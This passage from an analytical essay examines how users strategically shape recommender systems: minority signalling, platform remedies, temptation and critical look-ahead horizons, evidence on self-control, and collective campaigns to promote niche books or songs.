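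Haupt and colleagues put the problem more strongly in the abstract of a 2023 talk, writing that minority users "must specifically avoid signaling interest in mainstream content". In this example, they have to do so only if the platform already believes that their group dislikes such content. Haupt summarizes the paper more cautiously in his *Curriculum Vitæ*, mentioning equilibria in which the minority does not underconsume content that everyone likes.

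Haupt and colleagues also have a general theorem about this harm. In any naive platform equilibrium with two groups, one of which distorts its behaviour, a member of that group would be at least as well off if the other members watched what they liked and the platform adjusted its rule. Their explanation is that distortion makes the group's tastes look more extreme than they are, so the platform requires more extreme behaviour before it recognises anyone as a member.

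Distortion can also make a group easier to recognise, so that claim is too strong in general. Suppose that minority users like only 40 percent of mainstream videos and the rest of the example is unchanged. In equilibrium, minority users still skip every mainstream video and still get 1.92. If the other minority users started watching the mainstream videos they liked, an empty record would be weaker evidence that a user belonged to the minority, and the platform would show mainstream content to people with empty records. A minority user would then get about 1.38 if she also watched honestly, and 1.25 if she kept skipping. Skipping can therefore help the group when mainstream content is a poor substitute for its own, although it hurts the group when the two are nearly as good for its members.

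Real groups are also less uniform than those in the model. Ellen Simpson, Bryan Semaan and Andrew Hamann based a study on interviews with 16 LGBTQ users in 2020, according to the University of Colorado's *CMCI researchers dive into 'dual experience' of LGBTQ users on TikTok*. One was a Black student whose feed was full of gay TikTok, but almost all of it was white. Behaving more like a typical member of the group would not have helped her. The interviewees also felt that one unusual click, or watching the wrong video for too long, could change their feeds significantly. Minority users in the model act on the same fear, but the interviews don't establish that TikTok reacts this way or that these users avoided mainstream videos they liked.

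### Smaller minorities

Whether users skip videos they like or watch videos they don't depends on what the platform shows people when it can't tell which group they belong to. Suppose the minority is 5 percent of users instead of 45, with the original tastes. The platform then shows majority content to everyone who hasn't watched a minority video, since they almost certainly belong to the majority. Minority users therefore gain a great deal by watching at least one minority video and nothing by skipping mainstream content.

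Minority users therefore plan to watch every minority video they come across, including the 10% they dislike. One respondent to the TikTok survey described doing something similar, "even if I don't really love the content". This strategy lowers a minority user's payoff by 0.033 in the cold start and raises it by 0.039 later. Overall, it helps only slightly. Her payoff is 1.03, compared with 1.02 if she watches only what she likes, and a majority user's is 2.43.

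Members of the 45 percent minority, by contrast, did worse than under honest viewing but still better than majority users, because the platform never misclassified them. So signalling doesn't always hurt the smaller group most.

Haupt and colleagues had not posted a revision of their paper by April 2026, but Haupt has since studied this contrast in a simpler model, in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025). The model takes the noise in the platform's data as given and assumes that each user likes only her own group's content. If the noise affects both groups in the same way, minority content gets at most a share of recommendations equal to the minority's share of users. If the noise affects them differently, minority content can get anywhere from no recommendations to twice that share, which is 20 percent for a minority of 10 percent.

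To reach that limit, all minority users and an equal number of majority users must send the same signal. Anyone who sends it is then equally likely to belong to either group, so the platform can do no better than to show minority content to all of them. The remaining majority users send a different signal and get the content they like.

Both examples fit this pattern. In the 5 percent example, the two groups' records are mirror images, and only 1.4 percent of users get minority content. In the 45 percent example, only minority users skip mainstream content, and 74 percent of users get minority content. In his doctoral thesis, *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, Haupt (2025) suggests that users can cause this kind of asymmetry themselves through costly efforts to make their tastes clearer.

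### Over-representing minorities

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes a platform could make without knowing everyone's true tastes. One is to treat a minority as larger than it is in the data, for example by training the recommender on extra copies of minority users' records. Machine-learning engineers already rebalance data sets this way for other purposes.

In the 5 percent example, suppose the platform acts as if the minority were 15 percent of users. It then assigns a lower probability to a user it can't place being in the majority, so it shows her mainstream content, which both groups like. Minority users stop watching videos they dislike, and their payoff rises from 1.03 to 2.22. Majority users now get mainstream content when the platform can't place them, and their payoff falls from 2.43 to 2.30. Because there are 19 of them for every minority user, the average payoff also falls,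 from 2.36 to 2.30. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Many people would accept it here, since the majority loses little and the minority gains a lot, but a company that judged the change by average satisfaction would reject it.

The same remedy has no effect in the equilibrium where the 45 percent minority skips mainstream content. The platform believes that minority users never watch mainstream content, and extra copies of their records contain no views of it that would change this belief.

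### An automatic incognito mode

A platform could instead promise to ignore what people do with a certain type of content. Haupt and colleagues imagine an incognito mode that switches on automatically when someone watches a video of that type. Formally, the platform uses only rules whose recommendations don't depend on how much of that type a user has watched. Mainstream content is the obvious candidate, because watching it is weak evidence of which group a person belongs to.

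How well this works in the 45 percent example depends on how much the platform ignores. If it stops using views of mainstream content to sort individuals but still counts them in its overall totals, minority users can watch what they like, and the platform learns that both groups like mainstream content. This leads to the better equilibrium, with payoffs of 2.22 and 2.30.

But suppose the platform discards these views and chooses only between minority and majority content. It then has less information about each user. Someone who has watched neither is more likely to belong to the majority, so the platform shows her majority content. Minority users enjoy the cold start more, because they can watch mainstream videos freely, but afterwards they often get the wrong recommendations. Their total falls from 1.92 to 1.03, while majority users' total rises to 2.43. Haupt and colleagues note a similar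 trade-off in their own example, where a more enjoyable cold start leads to worse recommendations.

They argue that a promise to ignore data can't introduce a worse equilibrium, because taking options away from one player never creates new equilibria. This isn't true in general. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one prisoner loses the option to confess, the outcome in which only the other confesses becomes an equilibrium, and it is the worst outcome for the prisoner who stays silent. A platform would have to check in each case whether its promise introduces a worse equilibrium.

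Spotify offers something close to this remedy, but listeners have to switch it on. *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), written by Spotify engineers, describes a button that makes the recommender treat music streamed from a chosen playlist as if "those streams didn't happen". The engineers applied it to the few central systems that store each listener's tastes, on which nearly all of Spotify's recommendations depend. Spotify later extended the option to single tracks, though it promises only to "lessen" the effect of those streams. In September 2026, it added a switch that keeps children's and family music out of recommendations, as Greenbaum (2026) reports in *Parents Have Been Waiting Years For This New Spotify Setting*.

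Children's music is a good candidate for exclusion because it often reveals nothing about the account holder's own taste. Mainstream music is harder to exclude. It may reveal little about which minority a listener belongs to, but a recommender that ignored it altogether would lose the evidence that she likes it. Users also have to believe that the platform will keep its promise to exclude the music.

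### A redesigned cold start

The platform can also change what it shows during the cold start. Ideally, everyone would enjoy this content, and it would reveal their tastes. Haupt and colleagues define one type of content as higher quality than another if every group likes it at least as much, and as more informative if the groups differ more in how much they like it. They prove that higher-quality content improves the cold start if people watch it as they did the content it replaces. More informative content improves the later recommendations if people watch honestly.

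Few types of content are better in both respects. In the 45 percent example, three possible mixes would have the following effects on users who watched only what they liked. The platform can be certain which group a user belongs to only if she watches a video that the other group never watches.

| Cold-start mix | Payoff now (minority / majority) | Chance of certain identification (minority / majority) |
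|---|---|---|
| Mainstream only | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0% / 0% |
| Equal amounts of all three | 0.60 / 0.63 | 26% / 28% |
| Half minority, half majority | 0.45 / 0.50 | 36% / 39% |

Designers of ordinary recommenders face a similar choice. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that new users can easily rate popular items because they know them, but these ratings carry little information because most people like such items. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommenders, shows random items in its start-up phase to sample the full range of each user's tastes.

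Haupt and colleagues suggest showing content that is somewhat personalised but still likely to please. A platform would need some idea of who the user is to choose this content, and it has the least information about users during the cold start.

A longer cold start would also reduce the need to signal. If it were three times as long and the future had the same weight, minority users would give up 0.90 by skipping mainstream content and save only 0.39, so they would watch it. But everyone would then spend three times as long with a random feed, in which a third of the videos are of a type they never like.

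## Tempted users: how far ahead a person must look to steer an engagement-driven system

The minority users in Haupt and colleagues' model always act deliberately, even when they skip videos they like. Real people also watch videos they later wish they hadn't. Someone who opens an app for one cooking video and closes it forty minutes later leaves a record that looks like forty minutes of satisfaction. If her preferences are inconsistent in this way, she has to counteract her own viewing record to get the feed she wants.

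Shirali's model gives the exact number of steps a user must look ahead for steering the system to be worthwhile. That number can be one or a hundred, depending on how good the tempting items are.

### Two systems in one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in front of her. The host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, even though she was hoping he would take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, he would probably be right to refill it.

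The model represents a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. After each item, System 1 wants another with probability $p$, and if it does, the user continues automatically. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 also decides whether to open the app.

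System 2 remains interested after each item with probability $q$. An item is worth $v$ on average while the interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and every item costs $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once her interest ends she wants to leave, but she can't until system 1 lets go. The expected net value $S$ of a visit and the expected number of items $T$ are

$$S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

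Temptation lengthens the visit and lowers its value. With invented values of 1.5 for $v$ and 1 for $W$, different kinds of content have these effects:

| Content | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| No temptation ($q=0.8$, $p=0$) | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting ($q=0.83$, $p=0$) | 6 | 3.0 |
| More tempting ($q=0.8$, $p=0.5$) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more tempting ($q=0.8$, $p=0.71$) | 7.5 | 0 |
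| More tempting still ($q=0.8$, $p=0.75$) | 0 | 0 |

A platform that counts only items per visit can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making its content more tempting, visits get longer until they are worth nothing to her, and then she quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only $p$, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero net value. Some temptation can be good for her if tempting content is also more valuable, but in their example, maximum engagement still leaves her with zero net value.

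The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it treats what they do as evidence of what they want. *Recommended Selves*, a philosophy paper from 2026, goes further and argues that nobody can infer second-order preferences, such as a wish not to fall for clickbait, from behavioural data, so a recommender would have to ask people about them. Shirali's model is a partial exception, because its users can express such a wish by refusing something they would enjoy.

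### Refusing a song

Shirali divides the roles of the two systems more simply. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 alone determines how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm's objective is to maximize engagement.

One of Shirali's examples is a woman who uses a music service while she works. Calm music helps her concentrate, but she also likes a singer whose songs hold her attention longer and distract her. The model has only two items, calm music and the singer, and everyone stays longer with the singer. Users like her get a higher reward from calm music, while the others, whom I'll call fans, get a higher reward from the singer. A user's type describes what she wants in one session, so the same woman may well be a fan in the evening.

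The users move first, and each type commits to a habit, which is a probability of accepting each item. The algorithm has these habits as input but not the current user's type. It updates its estimate of the type after every acceptance or refusal and shows whatever should bring the most engagement over its own horizon.

Refusing the singer helps the listener because it gives the algorithm evidence that she isn't a fan and reduces the engagement it can expect from playing the singer to people like her. Suppose the singer holds her twice as long as calm music does. If she accepts the singer more than half the time, the algorithm will favor the singer even when it has identified her type exactly. But each time she refuses, she gives up some reward from the song.

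Shirali's Theorem 4.1 shows that the algorithm's best response is to play the singer if a weighted sum over user types is zero or more. For each type, the algorithm takes the time it would get from the singer, allowing for refusals, and subtracts the time it would get from calm music. It weights this difference by the probability of that type and by a factor that depends on the algorithm's discount factor and the type's habits.

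The listener's influence therefore depends on how hard everyone else is pulling the other way. Her steerable set consists of the habits that would make the algorithm open with calm music in spite of the other users. If $\lambda$ is her type's share of users, $t_b$ the time she spends on calm music and $m$ the total vote of the other types, the set contains at least one habit exactly when

$$\lambda\,t_b\ \ge\ m.$$

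It then includes refusing the singer every time, and usually accepting the singer now and then.

In this case, she gives up nothing to steer the algorithm. It recommends calm music first, she accepts it, and the algorithm never recommends the singer. It doesn't matter how far ahead she looks, because she never has to carry out the refusals she has committed to.

### The critical horizon

If the steerable set is empty, for example because few people want calm music, the algorithm opens with the singer whatever she does. She can accept every time and get a reward of $r(a)$ at each step. Or she can refuse, get nothing at the first step, and get calm music worth $r(b)$ at every step after that. One refusal is enough, since fans never refuse the singer. With a discount factor of $g$, she should refuse if

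$$\frac{g\,r(b)}{1-g}>\frac{r(a)}{1-g},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{1}{1-g}>\frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}.$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the critical horizon. If calm music is worth 1 to her and the singer 0.9, the critical horizon is $1/0.1=10$. She gives up 0.9 once and gains 0.1 at every later step, so she has to look more than ten steps ahead. Otherwise she accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm achieves its objective even though she moved first.

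The critical horizon is longest when the two items are worth nearly the same to the listener. It is 2 if the singer is worth 0.5 to her and 100 if the singer is worth 0.99. So a person must look furthest ahead when she loses little at each step. These small losses still add up. Over 1,000 recommendations, the listener in the first example would get 900 if she always accepted the singer and 999 if she refused once.

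The formula doesn't include how long the singer holds the user's attention. That duration affects whether the algorithm opens with the singer, but not what the user gives up by refusing.

Shirali calls the burden on users potentially substantial, but the burden of looking ten steps ahead is hard to judge. A step is one recommendation, so ten might take a few minutes on TikTok and a month on a film service. Session length also matters. If the listener will hear only ten items in all, refusing the first gains her nothing, however patient she is. And if the algorithm starts her next session with the same estimate of who she is, she has to refuse all over again.

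### A "not for me" button

Shirali then gives users a button that takes a little effort to press and has no direct benefit. Fans have no reason to press it when the singer comes on, so a listener can press it to distinguish herself from them without giving up the song.

Say that a press costs her 0.05 and that the singer still holds her twice as long as calm music. If she looks far enough ahead, her best habit is to press the button whenever the singer comes on and accept the song just under half the time. Her expected reward at the first step is then about $0.45-0.05=0.40$ instead of zero. With $t_a$ for the time she spends on the singer and $c$ for the cost of the button, the critical horizon becomes

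$$\frac{r(b)-\left(r(a)\,\dfrac{t_b}{t_a}-c\right)}{r(b)-r(a)}=\frac{1-0.40}{0.1}=6.$$

She can't accept the song more often than that, because the algorithm would then infer that she prefers calm music and play the singer anyway. Pressing the button reveals her preference, but the algorithm is still optimized for the time she spends listening. A button that took no time or effort to press would therefore lower the threshold only from 6 to 5.5.

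For the same reason, the button helps least with the most tempting content. If the singer held her attention ten times as long as calm music did, she could accept the song only a tenth of the time, and the 0.05 button would lower the threshold from 10 to just 9.6. Shirali is right that a small costly signal can greatly reduce the burden, but it reduces it only slightly when people probably want help most.

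The button also tempts users to free-ride. After a press, the algorithm switches to calm music whether or not she accepted that one song. A single listener could therefore press the button, accept the song every time and still get calm music afterwards, since one person hardly affects the algorithm's data on people who press the button. If everyone did this, the algorithm would learn that they stay with the singer anyway, and it would stop switching. The model rules out free-riding by treating all users of one type as a single player. It also assumes that the algorithm responds to the button, which real feed controls don't guarantee.

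### Is a far-sighted algorithm easier to steer?

Shirali remarks that when other users' influence works against the listener, an algorithm that looks further ahead enlarges her steerable set, so that even slight disengagement can sway the algorithm. This is true if the other users' influence stays the same, but that influence can depend on how far ahead the algorithm looks.

Let $g_A$ be the algorithm's discount factor, and let $f_a$ and $f_b$ be the rates at which a type of user accepts the singer and calm music. Before the algorithm multiplies by the type's share of users, the type's vote is

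$$\frac{1-g_A}{(1-g_Af_a)(1-g_Af_b)}\,\big(f_a t_a-f_b t_b\big).$$

For fans who accept everything, this equals $(t_a-t_b)/(1-g_A)$, which grows without limit as $g_A$ approaches 1. For listeners who always refuse the singer and always accept calm music, it is $-t_b$, whatever $g_A$ is.

Now suppose that 80 percent of users want calm music and always refuse the singer, while 20 percent are fans who accept both. Anyone who listens to the singer stays for two units of time, and anyone who listens to calm music stays for one.

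| Algorithm's effective horizon | Fans' vote | Calm listeners' vote | Opening item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step ($g_A=0$) | 0.2 | −0.8 | Calm music |
| 2 steps ($g_A=0.5$) | 0.4 | −0.8 | Calm music |
| 10 steps ($g_A=0.9$) | 2.0 | −0.8 | Singer |

The strongest habit available to the calm listeners is refusing every time. Once the algorithm looks at least four steps ahead, their steerable set is empty, even though they make up four-fifths of the users.

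The far-sighted algorithm opens with the singer to test whether the user is a fan. If she is, it gains an extra unit of time at every later step, and if she wants calm music, it loses one unit and then switches. Opening with calm music wouldn't reveal which she prefers, since everyone accepts it. The calm listener loses a song to the test, and she must now look more than ten steps ahead to refuse the singer, whereas with the short-sighted algorithm she didn't need to look ahead at all.

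Shirali's remark holds if the fans never accept calm music. Their vote is then 0.4 whatever the algorithm's horizon, and the calm listeners can accept the singer up to 25 percent of the time when $g_A$ is 0 and up to 32 percent when it is 0.9. But when the algorithm looks far ahead, the fans have no reason to always reject calm music, because accepting everything already gets them the singer. So a far-sighted algorithm may be easier or harder to steer, depending on what the other users do.

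### Knowing that you will be tempted

In both models, system 2 knows what system 1 is like. Behavioural economists call a person with this knowledge "sophisticated" and a person without it "naive". "Naive" has had a different meaning so far, so "aware" and "unaware" are clearer here.

In the last row of the table for Kleinberg and colleagues' model, $p$ is 0.75. An aware user stays away because a visit would leave her worse off by 0.5 on average. An unaware user who expects no temptation thinks the visit will be worth 2.5, so she opens the app, stays for eight items on average and loses the 0.5. If she never learns from this, she never quits, and the platform records only long sessions.

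In Shirali's model, a listener's lack of awareness can also undo the benefit of looking ahead. Suppose she underestimates how much the singer distracts her and thinks the songs are worth 0.98 to her instead of 0.9. She then believes that refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than 50 steps ahead. If she looks 20 steps ahead, she accepts the singer, although refusing would be better for her. If she wrongly thinks the singer is the better choice, she accepts the singer however far ahead she looks.

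### Evidence on self-control

The best field evidence comes from a 2020 experiment on American adults. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) analysed 1,933 people who had installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

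The researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78 percent still had limits tight enough to matter at the end of the study. The tool cut average use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks, though roughly half of that time went to other apps. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who expected no temptation would have no reason to pay for a limit on herself, so many participants must have expected to be tempted.

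Participants without limits or payments underestimated their use over the next three weeks by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Allcott and colleagues calculate from this that people underestimated the strength of temptation by about 25 percent.

A separate treatment tested whether people plan ahead. The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use of the apps by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the first three weeks and 12 minutes less for the next three, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Combining the two treatments in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48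 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes a day that the limits cut, because giving in to temptation now also increases the desire to use the apps later.

Participants knew that their present behaviour would affect what they wanted later, since they predicted the lasting effect of the payments quite accurately. They also learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so a far-sighted person would have cut back early to make the paid weeks easier. Yet their early reduction was only 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

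This casts doubt on the idea that ordinary users will steer their feeds by giving things up, since they would need to act on the same kind of knowledge. The comparison is loose, though. The app recorded how long people used each service but not what they watched, so the experiment couldn't detect anyone steering a feed. It also tested planning over weeks, and someone who doesn't prepare for a payment three weeks away might still skip a clip to improve the next ten.

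The effects also varied widely between people. According to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song note that tools like time limits are most useful to people who know they have a problem and want to solve it. They add that simply offering the tool would probably have had less effect, because the surveys guided people through setting their limits.

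The data are from before short videos became widespread. Bao (2026), in *Just One More Clip*, argues that short clips make self-control harder because each one requires so little commitment. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict the opposite if clips were no more tempting than longer videos, since system 2 would get more chances per hour to leave. *Can't Stop* (2026), a seven-day field study of 104 people, compared ways of interrupting short-video scrolling. A pop-up got people to stop fastest, but its effect faded quickly if they ignored it. People with low self-control benefited most from it, perhaps because it gave system 2 a chance to intervene that they seldom created themselves.

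In Shirali's terms, a time limit restrains system 1. If it kept the listener from spending more time on the singer than on calm music, the algorithm would not favor the singer, and the listener wouldn't need to refuse anything. The experiment's limits applied to whole apps, so they reduced the time available for both kinds of content. A limit on one kind of content would be closer to what the listener needs.

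Platforms could also take on the burden themselves. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes a recommender that favours enriching items over tempting ones, and argues that users choosing in advance would always pick it over an engagement-based system. That seems plausible for people who are aware of their temptation. People who are unaware of it would see little difference between the two systems, and a company that earns money from time spent has little reason to offer the choice.

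### Two items, known habits and fixed tastes

Shirali's exact thresholds depend on there being only two items, so when the listener refuses the distracting singer, the algorithm can only offer calm music. A real service could offer another distracting singer instead. If the listener had to refuse five tempting songs in a row before any calm music came up, the critical horizon in the example would rise from 10 steps to about 48.

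The model also assumes that the algorithm has full information about every type's habits from the start. This assumption is least convincing when the steerable set isn't empty, because the listener then gets calm music thanks to refusals she never has to make. The algorithm could learn about those refusals only by playing the singer to some people like her. The model also requires users to know what each item is worth to them, and it leaves out creators, who might respond by making more tempting songs.

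Finally, the model assumes that tastes stay fixed within a session but can differ between sessions. There is some evidence that they differ between sessions. *SwitchTube* (2026), which describes an experimental YouTube app, found that people wanted to start from a search box when they had something specific in mind and from recommendations when they wanted to relax. The assumption that tastes stay fixed is harder to defend over longer periods. In the model, accepting the singer a hundred times does not make the songs more tempting, whereas Allcott and colleagues found that using an app less now reduces how much people use it weeks later.

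## Users acting together

In Shirali's model, fans of the singer make it harder for the calm-music listener to steer the algorithm. Other users can also make it easier, and some people try to do this for strangers. TikTok users in book communities, for example, have organised to interact more with posts by marginalised authors whom they think the algorithm neglects. Whether such a campaign can work depends on how a recommender uses one person's behaviour to predict another's.

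### How one person's clicks reach another's feed

Suppose a platform records how many minutes two people spend on three kinds of video, and it has not yet shown Ana any chess.

| | Cats | Cooking | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Collaborative filtering fills in the missing entry using the simplest pattern that fits the rest of the table. Here, Ana watches everything for twice as long as Ben, so the platform predicts that she would watch chess for 6 minutes. That is longer than the 4 minutes she watches cats, so the platform shows her chess.

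Now suppose Ben enjoys chess but stops after one minute because he doesn't want a feed full of it. The prediction for Ana falls to 2 minutes, so the platform keeps showing her cats, even though Ben was only trying to adjust his own feed.

A single pattern is enough for two people with similar tastes, but a real platform needs many patterns. It has too little data to learn them all, so it may miss the tastes of a small group.

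### How a recommender loses a minority's tastes

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata model this problem with three tables of ratings, where a rating stands for any kind of interaction. The first holds what users truly like, the second what their behaviour reveals, and the third what the recommender learns. To get the third table, the recommender splits the second into patterns and keeps only those whose strength, measured by singular value, is above a limit $\alpha$. It then shows each user the item with her highest predicted rating, choosing the most popular if several tie.

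In an invented example, four popular books have 25 fans each, and a niche book has four. Every reader rates her favourite 1 and everything else 0. The strength of each pattern here is the square root of the number of fans, so it is 5 for each popular book and 2 for the niche one. If $\alpha$ is 3, the recommender discards the niche pattern and predicts that the four niche readers like nothing. It therefore gives them a popular book, which they don't enjoy. Fedorova and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two groups like entirely different items and $\alpha$ lies between the strengths of their patterns.

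Discarding weak patterns stands in for a more realistic process, in which the platform shows people items, records their responses and fills in the rest of the table. In that process too, a few missing responses can hide a minority's preferences. In one of the paper's examples, ten users rate ten items, and two of the users each like a single item that nobody else likes. If the platform doesn't test those 2 of the 100 user-item pairs, the sparsest of the simplest completed tables predicts that nobody wants either item. Other completed tables fit the data equally well, so the platform is likely, but not certain, to miss these preferences.

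### What the helpers have to do

Some majority readers now "uprate" the niche book, which means that they interact with it although they have no interest in it. Let $\eta$ be the rating they give it and $h$ the number of helpers. Fedorova and colleagues prove that the campaign succeeds if

$$0<\eta<\kappa \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha^2<\min\{\sigma^2,\ \eta^2h+s\}-\eta\sqrt{\bar n}\,A.$$

The first condition requires $\eta$ to be less than $\kappa$, the lowest rating that any majority user gives her own favourite, so that the niche book does not become any helper's top recommendation. In the second condition, $\sigma$ is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, $s$ is the sum of the squares of the niche book's genuine ratings, $\bar n$ is the number of popular books, and $A$ is the highest total rating that the helpers give to any one popular book. The proof also assumes that the niche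 readers like only the niche book.

With 20 helpers, five fans of each popular book, and $\eta=0.9$, the right-hand side is $\min\{25,\ 20.2\}-9=11.2$. This exceeds $\alpha^2=9$, so the recommender learns the niche pattern and recommends their book to the four readers. The next table shows how the result depends on who helps.

| Helpers | Strength of the weakest pattern | What niche readers get |
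|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | A popular book |
| 6, spread across the four popular books | 2.89 | A popular book |
| 7, spread across the four popular books | just over 3.00 | The niche book |
| 20, spread across the four popular books | 3.65 | The niche book |
| 20, all fans of the same popular book | 2.11 | A popular book |

Seven helpers are enough, although the formula doesn't guarantee it, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the last row, all the helpers like the same popular book, so the recommender mostly treats interest in the niche book as part of being a fan of the popular one. It then predicts that the niche readers would rate the popular book 0.50 and their own favourite 0.43. A campaign that recruits within one fan community could fail for this reason, even with plenty of members.

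Helpers would need to know a lot to choose $\eta$ exactly, including the platform's limit and the strength of the majority's patterns. Fedorova and colleagues give a short algorithm for finding a suitable value and show that it tolerates small errors in estimates of these quantities. They also extend the main result to groups whose tastes overlap, but give no algorithm for that case.

### Who gains and who pays

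In the example, the four niche readers gain 1 each, and everyone else's top recommendation stays the same. Readers of other niche books gain nothing, because the campaign helps only the book it targets.

Helping has drawbacks for the helpers that the model leaves out. Welfare is the sum of how much people like their recommendations, so rating a book one doesn't care about doesn't reduce it. The helpers also leave a false record of their own tastes, as the film viewer did when she ignored a comedy she liked. A recommender that showed two books at a time would put the niche book second on every helper's list. To prevent this when the platform shows $k$ items, Fedorova and colleagues require $\eta$ to be lower than each majority user's rating of her $k$th favourite.

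The platform may gain as well. A platform that wants accurate recommendations benefits because the niche readers now get the right book. Under Proposition 4.1, a platform that wants engagement, defined as the sum of all ratings, gains $\eta h$, which raises its payoff from 104 to 122 in the example. The helpers are giving the company more activity to sell advertising around, even if they see themselves as protesting against the algorithm.

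This result follows almost directly from the definition. The sum of ratings does not depend on what the platform recommends, so it would also reach 122 if all 20 helpers were fans of one book and the campaign failed. The result also assumes that the helpers' extra activity does not replace any of their usual activity. If they spent less time on books they liked to make room for the niche one, engagement might not rise at all.

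### An experiment with Goodreads data

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a website where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to pick which two of four young-adult books published in 2015 a given user had shelved. They then trained three more versions on altered data, in which 80 percent of the users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books swapped their other 2015 book for a book by one of ten neglected authors. These users also added one, three or seven older books by the ten authors.

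The researchers then took test users who had shelved one of the ten target books and offered the model that book alongside popular alternatives. The original model picked the target book in 47 of 149 cases. The version with one added older book picked it in 145. Adding more older books didn't help further.

Fedorova and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, because the share of the 21,310 test users for whom the model got at least one book right fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points. That measure is lenient, since random guessing would get at least one right five times in six. The share with both books right fell from 66.9 percent to 64.8 percent with one added book, and to 64.0 percent with seven. The 2.1-point fall means about 450 fewer users got a fully correct answer, while the model correctly picked the target books 98 more times. The two tests used different alternatives,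 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model became meaningfully less accurate for other readers.

The tests of target books also covered only people who wanted those books, so a model that had learned to recommend them to everyone would have scored just as well. The campaign was enormous. The researchers expect a smaller one would work, but they didn't test one because retraining is expensive.

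### Promoting a song with a few hundred playlists

Much smaller groups succeeded in a simulation in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024). There, fans of a little-known artist each add one new song to a playlist they own, hoping the platform will recommend it to other people. The simulation used a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users, trained on a million Spotify playlists.

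The fans' influence comes from where they put the song. The recommender learns which songs tend to follow which and suggests only the few that best match a playlist. If fans put the song in random places, they spread their influence over thousands of contexts, and the song seldom reaches the shortlist in any of them. One of the two strategies is to put the song right after the rarest song in the playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the data appear only once, so a single placement can provide most of the evidence about what should follow a rare song. The other strategy, which suits larger groups, is to put the song just before a popular one, so that many fans target similar contexts.

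Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure success by amplification, which is the share of test playlists for which the recommender suggests the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans altered. The last column below shows the song's reach, which is amplification multiplied by the share of training playlists altered.

| Playlists altered | Amplification, after the rarest song | Amplification, random position | Reach, after the rarest song |
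|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 22.8 | 0 | 0.5% of playlists |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 16.4 | 3.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 10.7 | 4.3 | 2.1% |

They report amplification of up to 25 for groups with as few as 60 playlists, and 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appears equally often. The song still reaches few playlists when the group is that small. With 2 percent of playlists, the popular-song strategy has an amplification of about 10, so the song reaches roughly a fifth of playlists.

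To find the rarest song, fans need to know how often each song appears across the platform. Public stream counts from 2024 were a good substitute for this information, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. Using these counts, a group with 1 percent of playlists achieved over 85 percent of the effect it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1 percent achieved about half.

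The harm was small and widely spread. Even when a group controlled more than 3 percent of playlists, fewer than 15 percent of the song's recommendations replaced a song the listener would have wanted. No other artist lost nearly as much as the target artist gained, and the fans' own recommendations stayed as good as before.

The two campaigns have different aims, though. The helpers in Fedorova and colleagues' paper try to get a book to people who already like it, so success improves recommendations by definition. The music fans want strangers to hear a song, and the simulation can't measure whether those strangers would enjoy it.

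### Rival groups and platforms that respond

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) argues that several campaigns will inevitably target the same system. These campaigns don't necessarily interfere with each other. In the book example, two campaigns for different niche books would both succeed if each had its own 20 helpers spread across the popular books.

Groups conflict when they want the system to respond to the same data in incompatible ways. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) analyses this for classifiers, which attach labels to data. Each group plants a signal in its data to try to make the classifier link that signal to the group's chosen label. Groups that choose the same signal and label are as strong as one group of their combined size. If equally large groups attach different labels to the same signal,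 none of them can be sure of success. The nearest equivalent in music would be two fan clubs that put different songs after the same rare track, though a recommender can suggest several songs at once and might include both.

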